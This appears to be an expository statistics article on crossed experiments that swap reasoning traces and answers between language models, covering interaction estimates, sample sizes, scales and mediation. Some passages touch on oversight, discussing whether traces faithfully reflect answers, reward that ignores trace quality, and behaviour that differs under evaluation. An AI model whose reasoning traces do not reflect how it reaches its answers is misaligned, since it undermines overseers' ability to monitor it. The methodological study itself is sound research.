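# Interaction effects when reasoning traces and answers are swapped between models

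## What is swapped, and what an interaction is

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Traces can be long. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-20b writes on average more than 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning for each problem from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers.

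The reasoning trace and the answer are separately marked pieces of text. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model with a template that puts the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. OpenAI uses labelled channels, "analysis" for the trace and "final" for the answer that users see. An experimenter can therefore replace the trace in one transcript with a different one. A crossed experiment systematically pairs traces from one source with answers, or answering models, from another, and compares the results with those of the original pairs.

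Swapping traces and answers is useful because a model has two routes to its answer. It produces text one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, so the trace can shape the answer. But the question and what the model learned in training may be enough to produce the answer with little help from the trace. Training doesn't necessarily determine which route a model takes. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with a reward that depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the output kept to the required format. A muddled trace therefore received the same reward as a sound one if the format and the final answer were correct.

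A trace's validity does not always match its answer's correctness. In one grade-school problem from *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), the model uses a wrong number in one step but then multiplies the error by zero, so the answer is still correct. The same collection includes a valid trace followed by a wrong answer. *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) observes that final answers often contradict the traces before them, and attributes this to competition between reasoning and recall of memorized answers.

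This matters for oversight because people hope to use traces to catch errors midway, detect misaligned intentions, and check that an output rests on sound logic (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*). All of these uses depend on the trace being related to the answer. This also matters to developers who train a small model on the output of a large one and want to know which part of that output passes on a skill or a bad habit.

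Suppose model A recommends a risky investment in 85% of its answers and model B in 5%. The gap could come from the traces, from what each model does when it writes an answer, or from some combination of the two. Ordinary transcripts can't distinguish these explanations, however many we collect, because each model always answers from its own traces. Separating the effect of the trace from the effect of the answering model requires having each model answer from the other's traces.

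### Three forms of the design

Experimenters have broken them up in three ways, which differ in what gets swapped and in what it makes sense to measure afterwards.

**Assembled text.** The experimenter pastes model A's trace above model B's answer and shows the result to a third party. The two factors are where the trace came from (the trace source) and where the answer came from (the answer source). Both texts are already finished, and no model writes anything in response to the swap, which limits what can count as an outcome. If B correctly answers 42, the answer stays correct whatever trace goes above it. Scoring these pairs for accuracy would therefore show no effect of the trace, but the experimenter would learn nothing because the pasting guarantees that result. The same is true of any other property of the answer alone, such as its length or whether it contains dangerous advice. The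 outcome has to be an effect on the person or model that receives the assembled text.

The third party can be a judge, meaning a language model that grades other models' answers. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had judges rule on whether an answer was correct, once with only the question and answer and once with the trace as well. The change in the verdict is the effect of the trace on the judge. Their main comparison adds or removes the answer's own trace, which is not a swap, but a swap needs the same kind of outcome. The third party can also be a person. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants said whether they thought an AI's answer was correct, and "false trust" was the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This measure uses correctness as a fixed label on each item, to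 check the reader's verdict against.

The third party can also be a student, a model that is trained on the assembled text and then tested separately. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) took 5,000 prompts with answers from Anthropic's Fable 5 and built two training sets from them. One kept Fable 5's traces, and the other replaced them with traces that a separate model wrote in the style of the student's model family. The answers, the student's starting model and the training recipe were the same for both, and the outcome was the student's score on coding benchmarks. *Compress-Distill* (2026) describes a similar comparison, in which students train on a teacher's raw traces, on versions compressed by another model, or on the answers alone.

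Neither study is fully crossed. Wang added a second teacher, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-SOL, and paired its answers with new traces from the same trace-writing model. But he had no genuine traces from that teacher, so a table of original and rewritten traces against the two teachers' answers has only three of its four cells filled, and estimating an interaction requires all four. His trace writer also read each answer before writing the trace that leads up to it, so his pairs fit together better than pairs whose traces were taken from another model's independent attempt would.

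In a **supplied-trace** swap, model B reads model A's trace and writes the answer itself. The experimenter usually prefills the trace, placing it in B's own turn as if B had written it, and B continues from there. The factors are the trace source and the answering model. Accuracy is a suitable outcome here because B produces the answer after the swap and could have produced a different one.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had seven reasoning models exchange traces on questions about whether one sentence follows from another and similar judgments. They measured accuracy and how closely each answering model's probabilities over the options matched the votes of 100 human annotators. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, used fixed roles, with three stronger models providing traces and four weaker ones receiving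 them in growing portions. The receiver either had to answer at once or could reason further first. All twelve pairings are mismatched, so a matched comparison has to use each model's results with its own full trace, which Cheng and colleagues report separately.

Replacing B, the answering model, with another model changes at once what the answerer knows, how it reads a trace and how readily it departs from one. The experimenter also needs to be able to insert text where the trace goes, which outsiders often can't do with the strongest commercial models. Hao and colleagues, who insert sentences into traces, left out closed models for this reason.

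**Crossed versions.** The experimenter prepares two versions of the reasoning and two of the answer, instead of taking text from two models, and combines them in every way. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, did this with solutions to grade-school mathematics problems that end in an answer line such as "The answer is 24". The reasoning above the line was either correct or corrupted (a plus turned into a minus, a number raised by one), and the line was either right or wrong. One model read all four combinations and gave its own answer to each. Garcia counted how often that answer was correct and how often it repeated the wrong line.

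The second factor can also be a passage of evidence instead of an answer. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, took passages that support the answer to a question and made an edited copy of each, with a different answer substituted throughout. A model wrote one trace from the original and one from the edited copy, then answered the question with each of the four combinations of trace and passage. When the trace and passage disagree, the answer shows which one the model followed.

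Crossed versions give the tightest control because the experimenter knows exactly what differs between two texts. However, someone made those differences by hand or by rule, and real traces may not go wrong in the same ways.

### The two-by-two table

All three forms lead to a 2×2 design, which combines two trace sources with two answer sources. The four combinations are called cells (see the textbook chapter *Main effects and interactions*), and each cell holds the rate of the behaviour under that combination. In the labels below, the first letter is the trace source and the second is the answer source or answering model.

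| | Answer from A | Answer from B |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace from A** | AA (matched) | AB (mismatched) |
| **Trace from B** | BA (mismatched) | BB (matched) |

A matched pair has both parts from the same source, so matched pairs lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The other two cells hold mismatched pairs.

A simple effect is the effect of changing one factor while holding the other fixed. The simple effect of switching from B's trace to A's is AA − BA when A answers and AB − BB when B answers. The simple effect of switching the answering model from B to A is AA − AB with A's trace and BA − BB with B's.

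The main effect of a factor is the average of its simple effects. The main effect of the trace is the average of AA − BA and AB − BB, which equals the average of the top row minus the average of the bottom row.

The interaction is the amount by which one factor's effect changes when the other factor changes:

(AA − BA) − (AB − BB) = AA + BB − AB − BA

Starting from the answer's simple effects gives the same number, so there is one interaction in the table, and it doesn't belong to the trace or to the answer. The right-hand side is also a comparison in its own right: the two matched cells minus the two mismatched ones. A positive interaction means that the behaviour is more common in matched pairs, and half of it is the average gap between matched and mismatched pairs. When the interaction is zero the two factors are additive, and any three cells are enough to work out the fourth. (All of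 this is in percentage points; on another scale the interaction can come out differently.)

Medical researchers have long used such tables and have names for two ways of reading them. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which patients received either an omega-3 fatty acid or a placebo, and either aspirin or a placebo. Comparing everyone on aspirin with everyone not on aspirin is an analysis "at the margins". Comparing the four groups with one another is an analysis "inside the table". Analysis at the margins is efficient, but it relies on the assumption that aspirin has the same effect with or without omega-3. Main effects of traces and answers are also comparisons at the margins, so they rely on the same assumption.

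Two invented tables show what can go wrong when it fails. The first uses the risky investment example again, in the supplied-trace form, and gives the percentage of answers that recommend the investment.

| | Model A answers | Model B answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace from A** | 85 | 5 |
| **Trace from B** | 5 | 5 |

A's trace raises the rate by 80 points over B's when A answers, and by 0 when B answers. The main effect of the trace is the average of these effects, 40 points, and the interaction is the difference between them, 80 points. The main effect of the answering model is also 40 points. If the two factors were additive, A's trace would have no effect when A answers either, and the top left cell would be 5.

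The two main effects of 40 points are correct as averages, but each swap in the table either changes the rate by 80 points or leaves it unchanged. The behaviour requires both A's trace and A as the answerer. A's training might, for example, have tied the investment to a phrase that appears in A's traces. The phrase would then have no effect on B, and A would not show the behaviour when given a trace without it.

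The second table applies to text assembled by pairing traces with answers. Models A and B tend to reach different answers to the same questions, and a judge sees each model's answer paired with each model's trace. The figures are the percentage of answers the judge accepts as correct.

| | Answer from A | Answer from B |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace from A** | 60 | 10 |
| **Trace from B** | 10 | 60 |

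Putting A's trace in place of B's raises acceptance of A's answers by 50 points and lowers acceptance of B's answers by 50 points. These effects average to zero, so the trace has no main effect. The answer source has no main effect either. Both rows and both columns average 35, so someone who looked only at those averages would conclude that it makes no difference whose trace or whose answer the judge sees. The interaction is the difference between the trace's effects on A's and B's answers (plus 50 and minus 50), which is 100 points. It can be as high as 200, even though the table's entries are percentages.

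Psychologists call this pattern a crossover interaction. Price, Jhangiani and colleagues (2017) illustrate it in *Interpreting the Results of a Factorial Experiment* with a study of caffeine and verbal tests. Introverts did better than extraverts without caffeine, but extraverts did better with it, so averaging over the two groups would have shown no effect of caffeine. They advise researchers who find an interaction to go back to the simple effects, of which a 2×2 table has four.

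The simple effects in the judge's table still don't explain why matched pairs do better. A judge could produce exactly these figures by checking whether the last line of the trace agrees with the answer, regardless of which model wrote either.

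## How the interaction is estimated from the cells

The tables above show exact rates. In a real experiment, each cell holds an estimate from a limited number of answers, and the estimated interaction combines the errors of all four cells.

Write Y for the rate in a cell, followed by two digits. The first digit gives the trace source and the second gives the answering model (or the answer source), with 1 for model A and 0 for model B. The interaction is then

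I = Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00

Zhao and Ding (2021), in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments*, use this definition. Regrouped, it is the difference between the trace's two simple effects:

I = (Y11 − Y01) − (Y10 − Y00)

The interaction is the difference between the top left cell and Y10 + Y01 − Y00, the value additivity predicts from the other three cells.

The sign of the interaction, I, depends on how the models are labelled. If 1 stands for A among the traces but for B among the answering models, the sign flips, and a positive value then means that the behaviour is more common in mismatched pairs.

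### Coding and the size of the coefficient

Researchers usually estimate the interaction with a regression. They assign a number to each trace source and each answering model, multiply the two numbers to make a third variable, and fit a constant and a coefficient for each of the three variables. The coefficient of the product measures the interaction, but its size depends on the numbers they chose.

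When the factors are coded 0 and 1, their product is 1 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere, so its coefficient is I. When they are coded −1 and +1, the product is +1 in the two matched cells and −1 in the two mismatched ones. Adding the matched cells and subtracting the mismatched ones gives four times the coefficient, so the coefficient is I/4. Here are the coefficients for the invented table in which model A recommends a risky investment 85% of the time when given its own trace, and every other combination does so 5% of the time.

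| Coding | Constant | Trace | Answering model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for B, 1 for A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 0 for A, 1 for B | 85 | −80 | −80 | 80 |
| −½ for B, +½ for A | 25 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| −1 for B, +1 for A | 25 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

All four rows describe the same data. Under 0/1 coding, the trace coefficient is the simple effect of the trace for the answering model coded 0, so it can be 0 or −80 depending on the arbitrary choice of which model that is. Only the codings centred on zero give main effects, and −1/+1 coding halves them.

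People have misread these coefficients. A commenter on the blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) describes a study of leadership and learning from safety incidents in hospitals, which coded small hospitals as 0 and large ones as 1. The coefficient was roughly +1 for leadership and −1 for the product of leadership and hospital size. The study concluded that leadership matters, and matters more in small hospitals. But the estimated effect in large hospitals was about 1 − 1 = 0, so the data showed an effect only in small hospitals.

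Some authors report I/2, a convention that goes back to Frank Yates's work on agricultural experiments in the 1930s. According to Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026) in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, Yates halved the interaction to give it the same precision as the main effects and to let readers recover the simple effects by adding and subtracting. In the investment table, the trace's main effect and Yates's interaction are both 40, so the trace's simple effects are 40 + 40 = 80 and 40 − 40 = 0.

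An interaction of 12 points can therefore appear in print as 12, 6 or 3. A single paper can also use more than one convention. In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) crossed two ways of presenting a decision to an AI agent with two sets of available actions, and measured how strongly a safety-relevant fact changed the agent's choice. Their formulas for the two average effects include a factor of ½, which their formula for the interaction omits. This is a good choice, but readers should know about it when they compare the interaction with the average effects.

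The regression may also describe a simple table in a needlessly complicated way. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, discuss a model from genetics in which one cell differs and the other three are equal. This model needs only two numbers (here 5 for the three equal cells, and 80 more for the other), whereas the additive model needs three. They suggest testing the data against both models. The test for the one-cell model is whether the other three cells agree.

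### Standard error and sample size

Suppose each cell holds n independent answers, each of which either shows the behaviour or doesn't. A cell with true rate p then has sampling variance p(1 − p)/n. The variance of a sum or difference of independent estimates is the sum of their variances, so

variance of I = [p11(1 − p11) + p10(1 − p10) + p01(1 − p01) + p00(1 − p00)] / n

When all four rates are near one half, each p(1 − p) is about 0.25, so the four add up to about 1 and the standard error of I is about 1/√n. With 300 items per cell, the standard error is 5.8 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about 11 points either side of the estimate. An experimenter who finds an interaction of 10 points therefore can't rule out zero.

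A main effect adds and subtracts the same four cells as the interaction but then divides by two, so its standard error is half the interaction's, at 2.9 points. A simple effect uses only two cells and has a standard error of 4.1 points. Rates near 0 or 1 vary less, so in the investment table, with 300 items per cell, I is 80 points with a standard error of 3.

The required sample grows with the square of the standard error, so an interaction needs four times the sample of a main effect of equal size, and an interaction half as large needs sixteen times as much. An effect's true size must be about 2.8 standard errors for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level. At rates near one half, the requirements are as follows.

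| True effect | Items needed per cell |
|---|---|
| Main effect of 10 points | 196 |
| Interaction of 10 points | 784 |
| Interaction of 5 points | 3,136 |

The factor of sixteen comes from *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, which assumes that an interaction is typically half the size of the main effect. For example, if the effect is 25 in one group and 15 in another, the main effect is 20 and the interaction is 10. A study with 80% power to detect that main effect has only 10% power to detect the interaction, and the few interaction estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times the true value.

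The post presents the half-size assumption as a reasonable default for psychology and medicine. In its other examples, effects of 30 and 10 give a factor of four, and effects of 40 and 0 give a factor of one. In general, the factor is four times the square of the ratio of the main effect to the interaction. I don't see a strong reason to expect the default to hold for swapped traces. If a behaviour needs both a particular trace and a particular answering model, as in the investment table, the interaction is twice the main effect and takes no more questions to detect. If one model's traces help every answering model by nearly the same amount, the interaction is small and may take thousands of questions to detect.

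Statisticians have argued since 1935 about how well factorial experiments detect interactions. Walwyn and colleagues recount how Jerzy Neyman, a founder of modern hypothesis testing, objected that experiments of ordinary size would leave interactions "practically undetectable", so an experimenter might trust main effects that differ greatly from the simple effects. Yates replied that only a factorial experiment can assess an interaction, and that researchers establish interactions over a series of experiments. Someone who varies one factor and guesses at the rest, he wrote, is "merely emulating the tactics of an ostrich". With swapped traces, too, one small crossed experiment may well miss an interaction, but experiments that swap only the trace can't detect one.

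Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives an example that resembles a common way of extending a swap experiment. A two-cell study has 80% power to detect an effect, and a follow-up adds two cells in which the effect should vanish. With the same number of subjects per cell, the follow-up has only 51% power to detect the interaction. If the effect shrinks by 70% instead of vanishing, the follow-up needs four times as many subjects per cell to reach 80% power, so a study with 100 subjects in total would need a follow-up with 800.

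The same post warns against inferring an interaction because one simple effect is significant and the other isn't. Suppose, with 300 items per cell, that A's trace raises the rate by 10 points when A answers and by 6 points when B answers. Each effect has a standard error of 4.1, so only the 10-point effect is significant. But the interaction is the difference between the two effects, 4 points with a standard error of 5.8, which is no evidence that the trace's effect depends on which model answers.

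A published interaction can also combine more than four cells. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, varied the output format, persona and urgency of a prompt over 164 programming problems. They predicted the result of each three-way combination by adding the three separate effects to the baseline, and called the difference between the observed and predicted results the interaction. With two factors, this difference equals I. With three, it also includes the interactions between each pair of factors, so it can't identify which combination of constraints causes the harm.

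Their largest remainder was −12.2 points, or about 20 problems, for GPT-4o-mini. The remainder is calculated from five conditions, with the baseline counted twice. If every pass rate were 80% and the conditions were independent, its standard error would be about 9 points. The actual standard error is probably smaller because every condition used the same problems. But their significance test compares two conditions at a time, so it doesn't test the remainder. Also, −12.2 is the most extreme of 40 remainders (eight combinations in each of five models).

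### Shared questions and repeated samples

An experimenter should use the same questions in every cell. If the mismatched cells happened to get harder questions, the difference in difficulty would look like an interaction. With shared questions, a hard question lowers the scores in all four cells, and most of its effect cancels in the interaction estimate.

The analysis can use this by computing the interaction separately for each question. With one answer per cell, each question's interaction is a number between −2 and +2. The average over questions is I, and its standard error is the standard deviation of these numbers divided by the square root of the number of questions. If outcomes in any two cells have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the variance of I is half what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The standard error in the 300-item example then falls from 5.8 to 4.1 points,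 as it would with twice as many questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons generally because they require only a change in the analysis.

A bootstrap gives an interval for I without a formula. The experimenter draws 300 questions at random from the original 300, allowing repeats, and keeps all of each drawn question's answers from every cell. They recompute I, repeat the procedure thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

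Resampling has to draw whole questions because answers to the same question resemble one another. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, warns that treating repeated answers as independent makes the standard error too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for the same reason, and cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

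Repeated sampling still helps, up to a point. With Q questions and K answers per question in each cell,

variance of I = V(questions)/Q + V(answers)/(Q × K)

V(questions) is the variance of the true interaction across questions, and V(answers) is the variance due to randomness in individual answers, summed over the four cells. If these were, hypothetically, 0.25 and 0.60, with 300 questions, the standard error would be 5.3 percentage points with one answer per question in each cell, 3.2 with ten, and still 2.9 with unlimited answers. Treating the ten answers to each question as independent would understate the standard error as 1.7 points.

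In a supplied-trace swap there is another source of randomness, because a model can write many different traces for one question. Suppose A's one recorded trace happens to contain an arithmetic slip. Ten answers written from it measure the effect of that slip very precisely, but they say little about A's traces in general. Drawing R traces per question, and K answers from each, adds a term:

variance of I = V(questions)/Q + V(traces)/(Q × R) + V(answers)/(Q × R × K)

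Adding questions reduces all three terms, adding traces reduces two, and adding answers reduces only one. But another answer usually takes the least compute to add, because it reuses a long existing trace. The bootstrap should still resample questions, keeping all of each question's traces and answers.

Some experimenters might instead try to reduce variance by lowering the sampling temperature, so that a model gives nearly the same output each time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against this. A model may behave differently at low temperature than in normal use, so the estimate would be more precise but might not apply to normal use.

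Questions may come in groups. *SameFact* used 300 pairs of scenarios and treated each pair as a unit, with repeated answers nested inside. Because many pairs came from shared templates, it also resampled 43 families of templates to check whether its main results depended on that sharing.

Having few items is a serious problem even when each has many generations. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had 20 items with 84 generations each, 1,680 in all. For an interaction in how often models complied with harmful requests, the ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.025, while a bootstrap over items gave 0.18. The interaction was negative in 99.5% of the resamples, but some resamples contained almost no harmful compliance, which made their standard errors unstable. The study reports 0.025 as its main result. The direction looks stable across these items, but 20 items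 and a rare outcome are a weak basis for treating either p-value as precise.

### More than two sources

With several trace sources and answering models, the table has a row for each trace source and a column for each answering model. Each cell is then a sum of four terms:

rate = overall mean + row term + column term + pair term

The row and column terms are the row's and column's averages minus the overall mean. The pair term is what remains of the cell's rate after subtracting the overall mean and both terms. In a 2×2 table, the pair terms are I/4 in the matched cells and −I/4 in the mismatched ones, the same as with −1/+1 coding. The table below shows invented rates, in percent, for three models.

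| | A answers | B answers | C answers | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trace from A** | 77 | 54 | 49 | 60 |
| **Trace from B** | 49 | 62 | 39 | 50 |
| **Trace from C** | 39 | 34 | 47 | 40 |
| **Column average** | 55 | 50 | 45 | 50 |

C's matched cell is 47, lower than three of the mismatched cells. But C's row and column averages are both low, so the expected score without a pair term is 50 − 10 − 5 = 35, and the pair term is 47 − 35 = +12. The other two matched cells also have pair terms of +12, and every mismatched cell has −6.

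A table of seven trace sources and seven answering models has 49 pair terms, of which 36 can vary freely. Berrington de González and Cox warn that a general test of so many terms is poor at detecting any specific pattern, so it helps to choose a contrast beforehand. The natural contrast here is the average of the diagonal minus the average of the other cells, which is 62 − 44 = 18 points in the table above. In a complete square table, each row and column has the same weight in both averages, so the row and column terms cancel. In a 2×2 table, this contrast equals I/2.

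The cancellation fails if cells are missing, and the contrast is undefined if no model both supplies traces and answers from them. No model did both in the twelve pairings of Cheng and colleagues, where stronger models supplied traces to weaker ones.

A positive contrast can arise even if models do no better with their own traces. For example, good traces may help strong answering models more than weak ones, whoever wrote the traces. If the strong models also write the good traces, the diagonal will be high for that reason alone. Berrington de González and Cox describe a simple way to represent this pattern, devised by the statistician John Tukey, in which each pair term is proportional to its row term times its column term. If this product accounts for the high diagonal, matching isn't needed to explain it. Data from only two models can't separate the two explanations.

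The pair term can't be separated from noise if each cell has one value and nothing indicates how much that value would vary on a repeat. Repeated measurements make it possible to separate them, as does reporting a rate p with its number of questions n, because p(1 − p)/n gives the approximate sampling variance.

The remaining option is to restrict the pair terms. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had one right-or-wrong result for each pairing of 1,348 models with 5,761 questions. Free pair terms would have required nearly 7.8 million parameters, one for each observation. They instead used about 14,000 coordinates to place every model and question on a two-dimensional map, where a greater distance between a model and a question lowers the log-odds of a correct answer.

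Two models based on Llama-3-70B differed by seven correct answers in total, yet one was better at adjective order and the other at logical deduction. The rows in that comparison are models and the columns are questions, but the same problem can arise when the rows are trace sources and the columns are answering models. Two sources could have equal row averages while each works well with different answering models.

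Testing more questions makes the estimates for these particular models more precise, but it doesn't show how other models would behave. How well the results generalise to other models depends on how much the pair terms vary between models and on how many models are tested. One can treat that variation as random and estimate its size. For medical trials run at a few centres, Berrington de González and Cox call such an estimate "extremely fragile" and suggest that listing each centre's results may be wiser. The same advice seems right for an experiment with three or four models.

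### Three meanings of "no interaction"

So far, "no interaction" has meant that effects add up in percentage points. Two other definitions are common, and the three can give different results for the same table. The figures in this invented example are again percentages of answers that recommend a risky investment.

| | Model A answers | Model B answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace from A** | 70 | 40 |
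| **Trace from B** | 40 | 10 |

Changing either factor alone from B to A raises the rate from 10% to 40%, a gain of 30 percentage points. Changing both raises it to 70%, a gain of 60 points, so the effects are additive in probability and there is no interaction.

**Additive in log-odds.** The odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are their logarithm. Going from 10% to 40% multiplies the odds by six, from 1/9 to 2/3. Multiplying by six again gives odds of 4, or 80%. The observed 70% is lower, so the interaction is negative.

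Under independent action, A's trace triggers the behaviour with probability p1, A as the answering model triggers it with probability p2, and the two triggers are independent. The probability that at least one works is p1 + p2 − p1p2. In this example, 10% of answers show the behaviour when A supplies neither the trace nor the answer, and using A in either role alone raises the rate to 40%. Each role therefore converts 30 of the remaining 90 percentage points, so p1 and p2 are both 1/3. Together they convert 5/9 of the 90 points, which predicts a rate of 10 + 50 = 60%. The observed rate of 70% is higher, so the interaction is positive.

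If the top left cell were 75, the interaction would be +5 points in probability but still negative in log-odds, because a model with no interaction in log-odds predicts 80 for that cell. Data Colada points out that an interaction coefficient in a logistic regression, which works in log-odds, can differ in sign from the interaction's effect on the probability.

Berrington de González and Cox give a real example from a study of lung cancer. Compared with people exposed to neither risk, the relative risk was 21.7 for smokers, 10.2 for people exposed to asbestos and 43.1 for people with both exposures. Adding the effects predicts 30.9 for both exposures, and multiplying them predicts 221.3. The data were compatible with the additive prediction and clearly below the multiplicative one, so researchers could report no interaction on the additive scale or a negative interaction on the multiplicative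 scale.

They argue that the purpose should guide the choice. The asbestos researchers wanted to know whether exposed workers needed a special programme to stop smoking. That depends on how many cases the programme would prevent, so the additive scale was appropriate. A developer who wants to know how many more harmful answers a certain pairing produces should likewise use the probability scale. Independent action is the better benchmark when the claim is that the trace and the answering model are separate causes, either of which is enough on its own.

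Log-odds are a suitable scale if the trace and the model's own inclination have additive effects on the answer. This is somewhat plausible for a choice between two tokens, because a language model gives each token a score and the log-odds between the two are the difference in their scores. But this reasoning applies to one choice on one question. Even if the effects add in log-odds on every question, they generally don't add in the log-odds of rates pooled over questions of varying difficulty.

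Additivity in probability can predict impossible rates near the limits. If the baseline were 10% and the separate rates were 70% and 60%, it would predict a combined rate of 120%. The interaction would have to be negative because rates can't exceed 100%.

### Which interactions a change of scale can remove

The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus (1978) described the general problem in *On interpretation of interactions*, a paper on memory research. If the rate of correct recall falls faster in one condition than in another, people are not necessarily forgetting faster in that condition, because recall is only an indicator of the information a person has stored, and nobody knows the curve that relates the two. Loftus drew four possible curves. The interaction remained under two of them, disappeared under another and reversed under the last.

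Whether some rescaling can remove an interaction depends on the order of the cells. Suppose the rates are 90 (A's trace, A answering), 40 (A's trace, B answering), 30 (B's trace, A answering) and 10 (B's trace, B answering). The interaction is 90 − 40 − 30 + 10 = 30. Replacing 10, 30, 40 and 90 with 0, 1, 2 and 3 keeps their order but makes the interaction 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0. Such a rescaling exists whenever each factor has a consistent direction, with one cell highest, the opposite cell lowest and the other two in between.

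Rescaling that preserves order can't remove a crossover interaction. In the invented judge's table, A's trace raises acceptance of A's answers from 10 to 60 and lowers acceptance of B's answers from 60 to 10. Any such rescaling keeps the first change positive and the second negative. The interaction is the first change minus the second, so it stays above zero.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, add a borderline category for tables in which one simple effect is exactly zero. The interaction then remains after rescaling, but only if the true effect is zero, and failing to detect an effect doesn't establish that it is. They classed only four of 66 significant 2×2 interactions in one year of the journal *Psychology and Aging* as clearly nonremovable.

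The table with one cell at 85% and three at 5% is a borderline case, because A's trace has no effect when B answers. If the three equal rates actually differ slightly, some rescaling would remove the interaction, but only an extreme one. Even if the two mismatched rates were really 10% and the rate for B with its own trace were 2%, additivity in log-odds would predict only 38% in the top left cell, compared with the observed 85%.

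According to a 2014 paper, *Buy three but get only two*, the smallest of the three effects (the two main effects and the interaction) always depends on the scale. The comparison uses Yates's halved interaction, I/2. A factor's simple effects are its main effect plus and minus I/2, so they have opposite signs only if I/2 is larger than the main effect. If I/2 is smaller than both main effects, there is no crossover.

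An interaction more than twice as large as one of the main effects is a crossover, and it takes fewer questions to detect than that main effect does. Showing that it is a crossover takes more questions than detecting the interaction, because both simple effects must differ reliably from zero, in opposite directions.

Berrington de González and Cox give a medical example in which one type of hormone replacement therapy was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight (relative risk 1.54) and a lower risk in obese women (0.67). No change of scale could turn this into a single consistent effect. But they note that such reversals are relatively rare, and that researchers who counted only reversals as interactions would miss important ones. Loftus's objection applies to conclusions about a hidden quantity, such as how strongly a model relies on its trace. If the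 question is how often a given pairing produces a harmful answer, the rate is the quantity of interest, and an interaction in percentage points needs no further justification.

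## Why crediting one channel can mislead

People often want to credit a behaviour to one channel, meaning one of the two parts that an experimenter swaps. They may say that the trace causes the behaviour, or that the answering model accounts for 70% of it. Several calculations produce such claims. Most are harmless when the interaction is zero, but each can mislead differently when it is large.

### Swapping one channel at a time

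Suppose an experimenter starts with model B answering from its own trace (Y00). They swap in A's trace (Y10), undo that, and then swap in A as the answering model (Y01). Neither swap shows what happens when A answers from A's trace. The full change from B to A is

Y11 − Y00 = (Y10 − Y00) + (Y01 − Y00) + I

In the investment table, the rate is 85% with A in both roles and 5% otherwise, so the 80-point difference comes entirely from the interaction (80 = 0 + 0 + 80). An experimenter who starts with the other model in both roles and makes each swap separately sees no change, and might conclude that neither the trace nor the answering model matters. If the experimenter starts with A in both roles instead, each swap lowers the rate by 80 points, so the two drops add up to twice the full change.

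The reverse happens when either channel is enough on its own. Suppose the rate is 5% with B in both roles and 85% in the other three cells, which makes the interaction −80 percentage points. Replacing A's trace with B's while A answers leaves the rate at 85%, so A's trace looks irrelevant, even though giving it to B would raise the rate from 5% to 85%. Tests that delete or corrupt a model's own trace start from a matched pair, so they can miss this effect.

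### Direct and indirect effects

The same problem arises in mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable (the mediator). For example, smoking might cause heart disease by raising blood pressure or in other ways. When the treatment is a hint added to a question, the trace can be the mediator. The hint may change the trace, which changes the answer (an indirect effect), or the model may use the hint directly from the question when it writes the answer (a direct effect).

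An experimenter can separate the two by crossing the trace with the question. In each Y term, the first digit is 1 if the model wrote the trace with the hint present, and the second is 1 if the question contains the hint at answer time. The total effect of the hint is Y11 − Y00. The natural direct effect, Y01 − Y00, is the effect of adding the hint to the question while keeping the trace the model would have written without it. The natural indirect effect is the effect of changing only the trace. It is Y10 − Y00 if the question lacks the hint, and Y11 − Y01 if the question contains it.

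The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) uses Y11 − Y01, because the direct and indirect effects then sum to the total. With Y10 − Y00, they sum to the total minus I. Measuring both effects from the hinted condition makes them sum to the total plus I. The table below shows all four choices for a case where the hinted answer appears in 85% of responses when the hint both affected the trace and is in the question, and in 5% otherwise.

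| Direct effect measured | Indirect effect measured | Direct | Indirect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the unhinted trace | With the unhinted question | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With the unhinted trace | With the hinted question | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| With the hinted trace | With the unhinted question | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| With the hinted trace | With the hinted question | 80 | 80 | 160 |

The middle two rows have the correct sum, but one credits only the trace and the other credits only the question. Kawakami and Tian (2026) call this a paradox in *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis*. In their example, blood pressure rises with smoking, and the degree of heart disease is the product of smoking and blood pressure. The analysis attributes all of the harm of taking up smoking to blood pressure, but none of the benefit of quitting.

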